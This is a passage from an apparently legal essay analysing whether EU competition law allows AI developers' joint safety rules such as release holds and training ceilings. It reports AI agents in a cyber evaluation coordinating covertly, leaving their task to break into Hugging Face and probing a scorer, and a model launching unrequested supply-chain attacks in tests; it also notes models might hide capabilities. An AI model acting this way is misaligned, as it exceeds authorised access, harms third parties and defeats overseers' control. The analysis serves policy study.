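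*Scotch Whisky Association* (2015) concerned a Scottish law that set a minimum price per unit of alcohol to reduce drinking. According to Taxlive's *Scotch Whisky Association*, the EU court ruled that EU law does not allow such a law if a measure such as higher excise duty may restrict trade and competition less, and that the national court must decide this after analysing all the relevant factors in detail. MacCulloch (2015), in *Protecting Health, or Protecting Trade?*, noted that both sides welcomed the judgment, though he thought the whisky producers were probably a little happier. The UK Supreme Court upheld the minimum price in 2017.

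On the burden of proof, the judgment required Scotland to support its case with specific evidence, but not to prove that no other conceivable measure would work. The national court had to decide whether it could reasonably conclude from the evidence that the measure was appropriate and necessary, and it could take scientific uncertainty into account. The authority therefore has some room for judgment, but only once it has produced evidence.

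The two cases also point to different dates for that evidence. In *Commission v Denmark* the Court referred to the data available when the state adopted its measure. In *Scotch Whisky*, where the law had not yet come into force, the national court had to consider the information available when it gave judgment. Evidence about AI can go out of date within months, so developers should assume both dates matter. They need to have enough proof when they adopt the rule and keep it current afterwards.

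### Whether companies may rely on precaution

It is uncertain whether private companies can rely on the precautionary principle at all. In *Pfizer* the court said that the decision to ban a product belongs to the public authority with political responsibility, not to the scientists. In *Commission v Denmark* Member States had the discretion because they may decide how much protection their populations should have. Nobody has elected AI developers to decide how much risk Europeans should accept. Janssen and Kloosterhuis similarly warn that a company's public-interest justification may really serve a commercial purpose.

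In a case about the French order of pharmacists, a professional body with functions under public law, the General Court considered it crucial whether the order had acted within its legal powers. Because the order had exceeded them, it could not rely on *Wouters*. A voluntary AI forum has no such powers to invoke.

There are, however, good arguments against requiring a private body to prove its risk more completely than a state would. The general formula for the exception does not include such a requirement. In *Meca-Medina*, the Court judged the International Olympic Committee's doping limit in light of the scientific studies published when the Committee set it, without demanding certainty. The AI Act also obliges developers to mitigate systemic risks, so the EU can hardly say that a company must wait for a disaster before treating the risk as real.

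A court would probably accept incomplete proof of a risk from developers, but not let them decide, as a state can, how cautious society should be. Developers would therefore do best to rely on a level of protection that a public body has already chosen, for example in the AI Act, and to present evidence that their models threaten it.

### What the AI evidence proves

The evidence on AI risk comes in several kinds, and a court would not give them equal weight.

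Incidents are the hardest evidence to dismiss. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers.

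This incident proves that current AI agents can coordinate, leave the limits of their task and break into a real company, which answers the objection that such behaviour is science fiction. However, OpenAI had set the agents a hacking exercise, so the incident is weak evidence of how a model behaves when an ordinary customer uses it for ordinary work. Nobody died or lost electricity or medical care, so developers would still have to prove that there is a risk of a more harmful attack, such as one that shuts down a hospital.

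**Capability tests** measure what a model can do under chosen conditions. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The Next Web reported the results in September 2026. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside the scope of the task. Such an attack compromises software that other organisations then install. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3%.

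These results are valuable because they come from a public body with no models to sell, and because the institute ran a comparison. They show what the model can do and how often it goes beyond its instructions when nothing stops it, but not how often the product on sale would do so, since OpenAI's public version refuses advanced cyber requests. This limitation matters less for Rule B, the release hold, because the rule exists to verify safeguards before release, and the danger of the model without them justifies that check. Developers could not use the same figures to justify a ceiling like the one in Rule C, which applies even to a model with excellent safeguards.

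**Controlled trials** can show whether access to AI changes what people achieve. The most relevant is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled reverse genetics, a technique for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. On the main endpoint, completing the core workflow, 5.2% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it. Chance could easily explain the difference.

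A claimant would lead with this trial, and it is good evidence. The researchers fixed their endpoint in advance and measured laboratory work directly, whereas most biological tests of AI only assess models' answers to questions. But if the two groups were about equal in size, the result amounts to four people against five, too few to exclude an important effect. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though this difference was also not statistically significant. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with AI being slightly unhelpful and with AI more than doubling a novice's chances of success.

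The trial also did not cover trained scientists, and it used models from mid-2025, so it does not prove that newer models are safe. But it rules out the claim that experiments have already shown AI turning novices into competent virologists, and a forum that made that claim would damage the rest of its case.

**Developers' own classifications** are weaker proof of danger. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" cyber level of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. The framework's April 2025 version defined that level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Such a finding would be important evidence if the underlying tests supported it.

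However, companies sometimes classify a model as risky without having established the risk. In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber as a precaution. In August, it said only that it "cannot rule out" that Astra would reach "Critical". Companies have good reason to act on such statements, but in court the statements would resemble Denmark's argument that a danger could not be excluded. The developers would have to produce the test results behind the classification.

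Anthropic's classification of its Mythos 5 model is more awkward for a defendant. In its system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic said in June 2026 that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Yet it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Each side could quote one of these statements, but they are compatible, since a model may help skilled people considerably without enabling a new kind of weapon. The members would need to state which of those dangers their rule addresses.

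**Expert synthesis** shows whether one study is an outlier and what remains unknown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and written with more than 100 experts, is the nearest equivalent to the scientific committee in *Pfizer*. It records that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. On loss of control, it found that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause a catastrophe but were improving in relevant ways, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. It came out in February, before the attack on Hugging Face. The report also makes no policy recommendations, so the developers could cite it as evidence of the danger but not as support for their remedy.

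Experts disagree most about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that people can no longer keep up. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts that spring about a different event, the arrival of AI that outperforms leading professionals in nearly all non-physical occupations. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050. These informed opinions may help a court understand why the members are worried, but no data yet allow it to choose between them. The forecasters with the shortest timelines also often work for the companies that want the rule.

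### Cyber, biological and loss-of-control risk compared

| Danger | Best evidence | What remains unproven | Strength of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on essential services | The Hugging Face attack and AISI's simulations | That a model would disrupt electricity, water or hospital care on a large scale | Strongest |
| Biological attack with mass casualties | Developers' tests and the expert synthesis, with an inconclusive trial on the other side | That AI enables people to carry out an attack they could not otherwise manage | Incomplete |
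| Lasting loss of control over AI systems | Agents leaving their task in July 2026 | That such behaviour would persist, escape correction and cause a catastrophe | Weakest |

Cyber risk comes first because the evidence includes a real attack on a third party and measurements by a government body. A court would still have to accept that a model able to break into one organisation might help someone break into another with weaker defences and more at stake, but that is a fairly short step. The harm would be of a known kind, since criminals have already disrupted hospitals with ordinary malicious software.

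Biological risk is harder to classify as real or hypothetical. The possible harm is far greater, and in *Commission v Denmark* the Court told authorities to assess seriousness as well as probability, but it did not say that extreme harm makes up for weak evidence. A biological attack also requires materials, practical skill and a person willing to carry it out, and the only direct test of practical skill was inconclusive. The risk is probably more than hypothetical, because the route to harm is well understood and developers' tests provide evidence for some of its steps, but a national court could decide either way.

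This is a problem for the two-part objective proposed earlier for Rule B. A court would most readily accept the aim of preventing mass-casualty attacks, but that part of the objective is also the harder one to prove. Developers could address this by adopting separate holds for biological and cyber capabilities, each with its own evidence. If a court then rejected the biological hold, the cyber hold would be more likely to survive.

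Loss of control comes last only if it means a lasting loss with catastrophic results. Its narrower form, in which agents exceed their instructions and damage someone else's systems, has already happened and belongs with cyber risk. The drafting matters here too, because evidence from July 2026 supports a rule against agents that break into critical infrastructure on their own but is a weak basis for a rule against superintelligence. If a developer treats the two as one risk, the court may call both hypothetical.

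Rule C is the hardest to support with evidence, because its supporters mostly want to prevent an intelligence explosion or a lasting loss of control, the dangers for which proof is weakest. It also resembles Denmark's policy, because it restricts every large training run regardless of what the resulting model can do. Rule B is more like the prior authorisation that the Court was willing to accept in principle.

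### When the evidence comes from the parties

A claimant will object that the developers produced much of this evidence themselves. OpenAI ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, held the agents' records and classified its own model. AISI needed OpenAI's cooperation to test a version without filters. If the industry controls access to the facts, it could exaggerate a danger to justify an agreement that suits it.

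The objection is serious, but it concerns how much weight the evidence deserves, since EU competition law does not exclude evidence just because it comes from a party. In *Cimenteries CBR* (2000), a case about a cement cartel, the Court of First Instance considered who wrote a document, for whom and in what circumstances, and whether it seemed sound and reliable. In *Wouters* the Court relied partly on the Bar's own description of accountants. But that description was fairly easy to check, whereas few people outside OpenAI could repeat a test on an unreleased model.

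The circumstances of the July attack strengthen the evidence. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. A company trying to invent a danger would not normally attack an outsider and admit it. OpenAI also paused some of its training afterwards, which suggests it believed its own warnings.

A developer's admission that its model is dangerous is less persuasive when the developer has something to gain from it. Before September 2026, a developer that made such an admission mainly risked losing sales and attracting regulators, although it may also have impressed investors. A developer that says the same thing while defending a joint rule is helping its own case. Documents from before the negotiations will therefore carry more weight than reports that the members commissioned to support the agreement.

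A claimant could effectively cite thezvi's complaint about restricted access, because an evaluator who sees only selected transcripts cannot tell a court whether the rest would have changed the result. The best answer is independent access. If trade secrets are the reason for the restriction, the developer can let the evaluator inspect the records confidentially and publish the findings. *Pfizer*'s requirement of a careful and impartial examination would suggest this approach.

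### What a sufficient evidence file would contain

No court has said what evidence would be enough for a joint AI safety rule. For Rule B, the cases on uncertain hazards suggest that the members should have the following ready before they adopt it, with a separate file for each danger:

1. An account of how the harm would occur, from what the model does to the injury that people suffer. It should identify the evidence for each step and admit which steps remain unproven.
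2. Test results for the relevant capability, stating which version of the model the evaluators tested, how many runs they made and whether safeguards were on. The results should include the margin of error, which becomes important when a model scores close to the threshold.
3. An estimate of how likely and how serious the harm is. A range with reasons is better than a single figure that nobody can defend.
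4. Evidence from people with no stake in the rule. A government institute's tests and a victim's own account are the best examples so far.
5. The evidence against the rule and a reasoned reply to it. For a biological hold, this means discussing the trial by Hong and colleagues and explaining why newer models might produce a different result.
6. The original records, in a form that an independent evaluator and, if necessary, the court can inspect.
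7. A dated decision showing what the members knew when they adopted the rule, followed by regular updates. If new evidence weakens the case, the members should relax the rule before a claimant asks them to.

An independent evaluator should assemble the evidence, because rivals who share unreleased test results with one another would create a separate problem under Article 101 TFEU. Most of the evidence on cyber risk already exists. For biological risk, the most useful addition would be a larger laboratory trial with current models. Developers who want a hold based on biological risk would be wise to fund such a trial and leave its design and publication to others.

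## Showing that the rule serves the objective

Developers who have proved a danger must next show that their rule reduces it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) assesses this requirement, called suitability, before necessity and strict proportionality. Under the CJEU's *ROGON v Deutscher Fußball-Bund* (2026), a measure is suitable if it is appropriate for attaining the objective. If it isn't, a court has no reason to look for a milder alternative, because the measure restricts competition without benefiting the public.

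A measure can be suitable even if it only reduces the danger. In *RRC Sports*, the Court considered FIFA's limits on agents acting for several parties to the same transfer. Chaparro Yedro explains that the Court found these limits suitable because an agent who acts for fewer parties has fewer conflicts of interest, which lowers the risk of unethical behaviour towards clients.

Rule B, the release hold, could likewise lower the risk of an attack without eliminating it. The developers would have to show that the evaluator can detect weak safeguards, that a hold makes members repair them, and that repaired safeguards make an attack harder. A hold that ended after ninety days whatever the evaluator found would fail on the second point, since a developer could wait instead of making repairs.

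### What "inherent" adds

The exception covers only the "inherent effect" of the chosen means, so any loss of competition must come from the safety mechanism itself. A release hold works by delaying a new model, so customers go without it for a time and its developer may lose sales to rivals whose models have already passed. These effects are inherent in keeping an unverified model from users.

Suppose the members also agree to freeze their subscription prices during the hold. The evaluator's work would be the same without the freeze, so the loss of price competition comes from the extra clause. A promise not to approach the customers of a developer whose model is on hold has the same defect. Members might well make such a promise, because a developer will hesitate to accept a hold that lets rivals take its customers, but it protects the developer's business and does nothing to prevent an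 attack.

A drafter can test any clause by deleting it and asking whether users would be less safe.

| Clause in a release hold | Source of the lost competition | Inherent in the hold? |
|---|---|---|
| No release until an evaluator has verified the safeguards | Customers wait for the model | Yes |
| The evaluator receives access to the unreleased model | Testing costs the developer time and money | Yes |
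| All members release their models on the same day | Faster members lose their lead | No, because each model can be ready on its own date |
| Members freeze prices during the hold | Customers lose price competition | No |
| Members leave a held developer's customers alone | Rivals stop competing for those customers | No |

The clauses on prices and customers would normally fail even earlier, as restrictions by object.

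Clauses that look like part of a safety scheme need more care. One of FIFA's rules on pay took away an agent's outstanding fees if the player moved to another club, even if the agent no longer represented him and had no part in the move. According to Withers' *The FIFA Football Agent Regulations under scrutiny by the Court of Justice* (2026), the Advocate General, who advises the Court, had assessed the pay rules together. The Court assessed this one separately, called the loss of fees arbitrary and classified the rule as a restriction by object, although it did not classify the cap on fees that way. An AI forum could make the same mistake with its penalties. If a member that broke a release hold had to stop selling older models that had nothing to do with the breach, a court might well assess that penalty separately too.

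Developers may reply that an extra clause only supports the hold, so a court should not examine it separately. This argument is reasonable for a clause that keeps the evaluator's findings about security flaws confidential until the developer has fixed them, but it is dangerous for a price freeze. If members insist that nobody would have accepted the hold without the freeze, they give the court a reason to treat the two as one agreement and condemn both. The drafter should leave commercial terms out and state that each member remains free to set its prices, pursue any customer and choose its own release date once the evaluator has cleared its model.

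### Consistent and systematic pursuit

A rule with no unnecessary clauses can still be unsuitable if it does not cover other conduct that causes the same harm. EU courts therefore require a measure to pursue its objective consistently and systematically. This requirement comes from free-movement law, which limits how far Member States may obstruct cross-border business. The CJEU had already applied it in *Gambelli* (2003), a case about Italian restrictions on betting, but the usual reference is *Hartlauer* (2009).

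Hartlauer, a company established in Germany, wanted to open dental clinics in Vienna and in Wels, in Upper Austria. Austrian law required an authorisation, which the authorities could grant only if the area needed another clinic. The Vienna authorities refused in 2001, after an expert counted one dental practitioner for every 2,207 inhabitants and concluded that the city had enough. The Upper Austrian authorities refused in 2006 on similar grounds, after looking at waiting times. Yet dentists who set up a group practice, a partnership of independent practitioners, did not have to show that the area needed one.

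Austria defended the system as a way to keep good care available to everyone and protect the finances of social security. Member States have discretion over public health, but the Court found that Austria was not pursuing its aims consistently. According to a summary on Lexploria, a legal database, the Court reasoned that group practices generally offered the same services as the clinics and worked under the same market conditions. Both could therefore affect Austria's aims in an equivalent way, according to the CJEU's press release.

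*Hartlauer* does not rule out every exception. Two months later, in *Apothekerkammer des Saarlandes*, the Court upheld a German law that allowed only pharmacists to own pharmacies but let heirs who were not pharmacists keep one for up to twelve months. The exception protected the family's interests, and a qualified pharmacist still had to run the pharmacy during that time. The Austrian exemption in *Hartlauer* had no comparable limits.

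In *RRC Sports* the Court applied the requirement under Article 101 TFEU. FIFA's no-approach rule barred agents from approaching or signing a player or other client who had an exclusive contract with another agent until the last two months of that contract. The existing agent could renegotiate at any time. FIFA said it wanted to give players a clear period in which to choose an agent. But the existing agent could prevent that period from opening by renewing the contract three months before it expired.

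White & Case reports that the Court of Justice of the European Union found, at paragraphs 212–213, that FIFA did not pursue this aim coherently or systematically, because existing agents were wholly exempt. The Court's press summary calls the result an "undue advantage" for those agents. The Court did not need this finding to refuse the public-interest exception, since it had already classified the rule as a restriction by object. But according to White & Case, the exemption for existing agents also meant that the rule produced no efficiency gain, which ruled out an Article 101(3) exemption, and it defeated FIFA's player-protection argument under the freedom to provide services.

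Austria and FIFA could both have closed the gaps in their rules. An AI forum binds only its members, so it cannot close some gaps. A court will probably be stricter about gaps the members chose to leave than about gaps they cannot close. But a rule that changes almost nothing is unsuitable, even if nobody is to blame for the gaps.

### Internal use of a held model

Rule B keeps a model away from customers but lets its developer keep using it internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an internal evaluation, so a hold on public release would not have stopped them. A claimant would compare this to *Hartlauer*, since the same model can cause the same harm through release or internal use, and the members regulate only release.

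The strength of this argument depends on the objective. If the members want to stop customers from using a model to prepare a biological attack, keeping the model internal prevents this kind of misuse unless someone steals the model or an employee misuses it. A court should therefore accept a biological hold that covers only release, especially if the members also protect the model against theft.

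The objective proposed for Rule B, however, also covers models that act outside their operator's instructions and disrupt essential services. An internal model can do this as easily as a released one, and perhaps more easily, because developers and evaluators sometimes switch off its filters for testing. The best evidence of the danger also comes from internal testing, which the hold leaves unregulated, and a court is unlikely to accept that gap.

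Members could fix the problem by removing autonomous harm from the objective, but they would then give up the part of their case with the best evidence. Adding conditions on internal use would be better. For example, until the evaluator has cleared a model above the capability threshold, the developer could run it only in an isolated environment, with continuous monitoring and someone able to stop it. The members should not ban internal use outright. The evaluator has to run the model to test it, and the developer has to run it to improve the safeguards, so a ban would prevent the hold from ever ending. It would also limit technical development and bring Rule B closer to a restriction by object.

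The drafter also has to define "release". If the word covered only general availability, a member could give hundreds of business customers a "preview" during the hold. The definition should include any access by people outside the developer, except to evaluate the model or fix security flaws.

### Developers outside the agreement

If one developer does not adopt the rule and continues to release models, both customers and attackers can use that developer's models instead. How much this weakens the rule depends on the danger.

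For deliberate misuse, the number of members matters less than what non-members offer. Suppose five developers have models that could help someone prepare a biological attack, and four of them join the forum. An attacker needs only the fifth developer's models, so the hold may achieve almost nothing. But if those models are much weaker, the hold denies the attacker help they cannot get elsewhere. An agreement between just two developers could be suitable if no other developer had models nearly as capable.

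Autonomous harm differs from misuse because each model adds a danger of its own. If five models were about equally likely to break into an outside system, proper controls on four of them would remove most of the risk. The Court reasoned similarly about multiple representation in *RRC Sports*, where fewer conflicts of interest meant less risk. A court should therefore tolerate more non-participation in a rule against autonomous harm than in one against misuse.

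Members can improve coverage by opening the forum to every developer on equal terms. They should also record which outsiders have comparable models and ask the evaluator to review the hold whenever an outsider releases one without safeguards. Ending the hold automatically would be simpler, but then one careless outsider could end it for everyone. In its review, the evaluator should consider whether the members' models would still add to the danger, for instance because they are cheaper or easier to use.

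The parties should not try to force outsiders to comply. Some frontier developers also sell cloud computing, and they could agree to refuse capacity to anyone who ignores the hold. That would extend the rule's reach, but a court could well treat it as a collective boycott, and therefore as a restriction by object. *ROGON* would not help, because a rule that affects outsiders must still not restrict competition by object.

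No court can reasonably expect a private agreement to cover every developer in the world, but the members should be able to show that their rule covers the models most capable of causing the harm. If a non-member openly sells the same capability without safeguards, the members will struggle to defend a hold meant to prevent misuse.

### The open-weight lag

Open-weight models make the problem of outsiders harder. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately and try to remove its safeguards. Nobody can recall the copies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lag the frontier by about four months.

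This lag limits how long a hold is useful against misuse. If the evaluator takes six weeks to verify a model's safeguards, the hold keeps attackers from capabilities they cannot download elsewhere, and after release the safeguards do the same for about another two and a half months. If the hold lasted twelve months, attackers could download a comparable open-weight model for roughly the last eight.

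These figures are only a rough guide, because the general lag may differ from the lag in biology or hacking. The hold might also lengthen the lag, since some developers train their models on the outputs of released frontier models, but the members would need evidence of this. They should measure the lag for the capability that triggers the hold and use it to set the hold's maximum length.

Four months of protection can still be valuable if defenders use the time. Software companies can repair flaws that a new model finds, so during a cyber hold the people who maintain hospital and electricity systems should get early, supervised access to the model. Biological defences such as new vaccines usually take longer to develop, so a short delay is less useful against a biological attack. The case for a biological hold therefore depends more on whether the safeguards keep working after release.

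A court would probably accept a rule that protects only temporarily, since the test does not require a rule to work forever. It would be much less willing to accept a hold that continued after an equally capable open-weight model became available. The agreement should require a review at that point and end the hold unless the evaluator can identify a danger that the members' model would add.

Open-weight developers may also want to join the forum. They could never satisfy a rule that accepts only filters run on a developer's own servers, even if their model lacks the dangerous capability because they removed the relevant training data. The rule should specify the protection a safeguard must provide and let each member choose how to provide it.

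### Exceptions for founding members

A court is least likely to tolerate exceptions that favour the forum's founders, because the founders wrote them. The obvious example is an exemption for models already on sale. Less obviously, the forum might exempt "updates" to existing models, which would help established developers most, or accept the founders' old tests while requiring newcomers to commission new ones.

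If founders exempt themselves from their own rule, a court could go beyond finding it slightly inconsistent and classify it as a restriction by object, as with FIFA's no-approach rule.

An exception based on risk is easier to defend, as the German pharmacy case suggests. For example, a member might need to urgently release a security fix, or give hospital technicians access to a model that is still on hold. The drafter should define such exceptions by what the model can do and who will use it, never by when its developer joined. Each exception should be open to every member, have an end date and remain under the evaluator's supervision.

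The forum must also enforce the rule evenly. In *CONI*, the Juventus case, the Court told the Italian court to check whether the football rules were part of a coherent and comprehensive system of sanctions. White & Case reports that the system should cover the various kinds of conduct that make up the infringement (citing paragraph 77). An AI forum that fined members for late paperwork but had no penalty for releasing a held model would struggle to show that it took the danger seriously. So would one that punished a newcomer for an early release but excused a founder for the same conduct.

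## Ruling out less restrictive measures

A release hold can reduce the danger of an attack and still fail the second limb of the test, necessity, because a milder measure might reduce the danger just as much. Under the test that the Court of Justice of the European Union repeated in *ROGON*, an alternative defeats a joint safety rule only if it restricts competition less and is equally effective.

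A less restrictive alternative does not make a rule unnecessary if it is also less effective. Warning labels on AI models, for example, would barely restrict competition, but they would stop few attackers, so a release hold could still be necessary. On the Court's wording, even an alternative with nine-tenths of the hold's benefit would not be enough, although it would make the hold much harder to justify when the court later weighs the harm to competition. In practice the comparison will be rough because nobody can count the attacks that a rule prevented.

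The developers have the burden of proof here too. If a court followed *Scotch Whisky*, the developers could ignore far-fetched alternatives, but they would have to address the obvious ones and any that a claimant supports with evidence.

### Haulage prices and road safety

The best illustration is *API v Ministero delle Infrastrutture e dei Trasporti*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2014. Italy had liberalised haulage prices in 2005, but from 2008 it reintroduced minimum prices, first for oral contracts and later for written ones. A body called the Osservatorio calculated the cost of running a lorry, including fuel, tyres, insurance, tolls and the driver's wages, and the law forbade anyone to pay a haulier less. Eight of the body's ten members represented associations of hauliers and their customers. For a vehicle of up to 3.5 tonnes on a journey of 101 to 150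 kilometres, the minimum was about €0.91 per kilometre. Oil companies, retailers' associations and the Italian competition authority were among those who challenged the figures.

Italy defended the minimum as a road-safety measure, but the Court found that the legislation mentioned safety only in general terms and established no link between minimum costs and safer roads. Nothing in the price required hauliers to spend the extra money on safety. The law also let the parties bargain freely over services of up to 100 kilometres a day, which made little sense if nobody could operate safely below the minimum.

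Those defects made the minimum unsuitable, and the Court added that the minimum went beyond what was necessary "in any event". Hauliers who charged less had no way to prove that they fully complied with the safety rules. EU law already regulated the danger directly through limits on weekly working time, rules on breaks, rest and night work, and roadworthiness tests. The Court called these rules "more effective and less restrictive".

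*API* was an easy case because the alternatives were both more effective and less restrictive. The Court also left open whether the public-interest exception could cover a price agreement at all. Its reasoning is still useful for AI, partly because the Court compared the minimum price with several rules taken together rather than with a single substitute. A claimant could likewise argue that common tests, an outside evaluator and the AI Act together protect the public just as well as a release hold would.

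Rule C's main weakness is that its ceiling on training runs has no exception for developers with excellent safeguards, just as the hauliers had no way to prove that they were safe. Rule B avoids this problem because a developer can end its own hold by satisfying the evaluator.

The Court's remark that rigorous compliance with the existing rules can ensure an appropriate level of road safety is more awkward for developers. A supporter of minimum prices could have replied that hauliers under pressure ignore the rest rules, but on the Court's reasoning, widespread disobedience supports stricter enforcement and does little to justify letting competitors restrict competition.

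### Disclosure in *RRC Sports*

The Court made a similar comparison about information in *RRC Sports*. FIFA's rules required agents to upload details of their work to a FIFA platform. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice rules on whether FIFA's rules relating to agents* (2026), FIFA then let clubs, players, coaches and other agents see each agent's clients, any sanctions, and details of every transaction, including the agent's pay.

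White & Case reports that the Court thought most of these transparency duties could in principle be justified, but not the one covering all transaction details (paragraphs 216–218). Anonymised, aggregated data would have been enough. A player can use the general level of fees to judge whether an agent's fee is normal, without knowing what a named agent earned from a particular transfer.

The Court also distinguished between recipients when it applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Agents could upload their data to FIFA, which needed it to check compliance, but FIFA could not disclose the details of every transaction to the market. The GDPR protects only individuals, so it would rarely apply to test results for an AI model, but a forum could sensibly copy the arrangement by giving the evaluator each developer's full results and the members only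 totals.

Aggregating data works less well in AI than in football. An average over thousands of transfers hides each deal, but in a forum of four developers, each member can subtract its own figures and make a good guess at the rest. Some safety information is also useless in aggregated form, because an engineer cannot fix a flaw knowing only the average number of flaws per model. Developers who want to share such details should explain why aggregated figures would not be enough, and should leave out anything about prices, customers or launch dates.

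The Court left the comparison to the court in Mainz for most of FIFA's other rules. That court must check, for example, whether a milder measure would work as well as the cap on agents' fees (paragraphs 192–195). The answer is hard to predict, because other tribunals had already disagreed about the same rules. White & Case notes that the Court of Arbitration for Sport considered the cap a restriction by effect only and thought that the challenged rules met the conditions of the exception. But Latham & Watkins reports that an English Football Association tribunal found the cap restrictive by both object and effect in November 2023. A court in Dortmund had blocked FIFA's rules that May, and a higher court upheld the injunction in 2024. Courts and tribunals could be equally divided over a joint AI rule that applied throughout the EU.

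### How close the test comes to indispensability

Clifford Chance likens the necessity test in *CD Tondela* to the requirement in Article 101(3) TFEU that restrictions be indispensable. Under the older wording, a court could concentrate on the rule itself, but now it has to consider what the parties could have done instead.

Clifford Chance is right about the wording, but the change is probably smaller than it sounds. In 2014 the Court already compared minimum haulage prices with less restrictive rules, citing *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina*. The main change is that a defendant can no longer hope that a court will skip this comparison, as the Court largely did for the Netherlands Bar.

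Under the Commission's 2004 guidelines on Article 101(3) TFEU, companies need not consider hypothetical or theoretical alternatives, and the Commission intervenes only where it is reasonably clear that realistic and attainable ones exist. If the two tests really are close, developers could ask a court to apply the same limit to the public-interest exception. They could not insist on it, because the guidelines do not bind the Court. The guidelines also concern economic benefits, where companies usually know their own business best, and there is no equivalent reason to trust a developer's judgement about public safety.

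*RRC Sports* contains a related comparison for dominant bodies under Article 102 TFEU. According to Batchelor and colleagues, such a body may be exploiting the people it regulates if a reasonably effective association in its position would have chosen different rules that could achieve the same objectives and were significantly less harmful to the people concerned (paragraph 273). The word "significantly" leaves a dominant body some margin that the necessity test does not expressly give. But the comparison also makes evidence of what similar organisations do relevant. A dominant AI forum would have trouble defending its rule if another forum achieved the same safety with a milder one.

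### A ladder of alternatives for AI

The table arranges the main options for reducing AI risk roughly by how much they restrict competition. To defend a measure, developers need evidence that the less restrictive ones are insufficient, alone and in combination.

| Measure | What it achieves | Evidence that it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer's own policy | The developer can act at once, without negotiating | Developers weaken their safeguards when a rival gets ahead |
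| Sharing vulnerability data | Developers repair flaws that others have found | Attacks succeed through flaws that members already knew about |
| Common tests without commitments | Customers and authorities can compare models | Members release models despite bad results |
| Embedded independent evaluators | Outsiders find problems that the developer missed or played down | Members overrule the evaluators or limit their access |
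| Public regulation | Binding duties for every provider on the EU market | The law does not cover the danger, or authorities can act only after release |
| Conditional release holds | Users get a model only after someone has verified its safeguards | The harm arises during training or internal use |
| Fixed limits on development | Developers train smaller models, whatever their safeguards | Developers reach the same capabilities with less computing power |

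The order is debatable. Public regulation can restrict a market more than any private agreement, but rivals can obey it without coordinating, and Article 101 TFEU applies to coordination.

Sharing vulnerability data is the easiest form of cooperation to defend. If one developer discovers a phrase that makes models ignore their safeguards, the others can test for it and repair their own models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced in 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. A court would therefore treat sharing as a realistic alternative. However, it does not help against undiscovered flaws, and it depends on companies choosing to fix the known ones. The most useful evidence that sharing alone is not enough would be a record of when each member fixed each shared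 flaw, if it showed that some members had released new models with known flaws unfixed.

**Common tests without commitments** put more pressure on a developer, because customers can see that its model did worse than a rival's. This may be enough for dangers that hurt the customer, since a business will avoid a model that deletes its files. But the business has much less reason to avoid a model that helps a stranger make a pathogen, and the stranger may prefer that model. Developers defending a hold meant to prevent biological attacks should make this point early, because it explains why the market pressure that works for ordinary quality fails to prevent harm to outsiders.

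**Embedded independent evaluators** are the less restrictive measure closest to a release hold. Rule B adds to Rule A only that the evaluator must approve the release, so whether Rule B is necessary depends on what developers would do after a bad result under Rule A. If they would repair the model before release anyway, because publication would embarrass them, Rule B restricts them without improving safety. But if they would release the model and promise to repair it later, Rule B can block the release, which Rule A cannot do.

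Nobody knows yet which of these would happen. The forum could find out by running Rule A first and recording how members respond, and a claimant will say that the developers should have done so. The developers can answer that a court should not require a catastrophe as proof, and the cases on uncertain hazards support them. But a trial period would produce evidence long before any catastrophe. If a developer released one model against an evaluator's advice, that would be a strong argument for a hold, even if no one misused the model. If the evaluator's main complaint is limited access, however, the forum should try the milder remedy of better access before it restricts releases.

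**Fixed limits on development** are justified only if no other measure on the ladder would work as well. Rule C fails this test if its aim is to prevent misuse, because a release hold keeps an unsafe model from attackers and lets research continue. Its supporters would have to rely on dangers that arise before release, such as agents escaping from an internal test. Even against those dangers, members could isolate the model, monitor it, or stop a run when tests detect a dangerous capability. Each of these measures restricts competition less than a fixed limit, because a developer whose model behaves well can continue.

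The best argument for a ceiling is that tests may not detect the danger in time. A model might hide what it can do, or become dangerous between two tests. If that were true, only a limit that did not depend on testing would work. But a forum that also wants a release hold would weaken its case for the hold by making this argument, since the hold relies on the same tests. The members could argue that tests are reliable for biological misuse but not for loss of control. They would then need evidence for that difference, and their evidence on lasting loss of control is their weakest.

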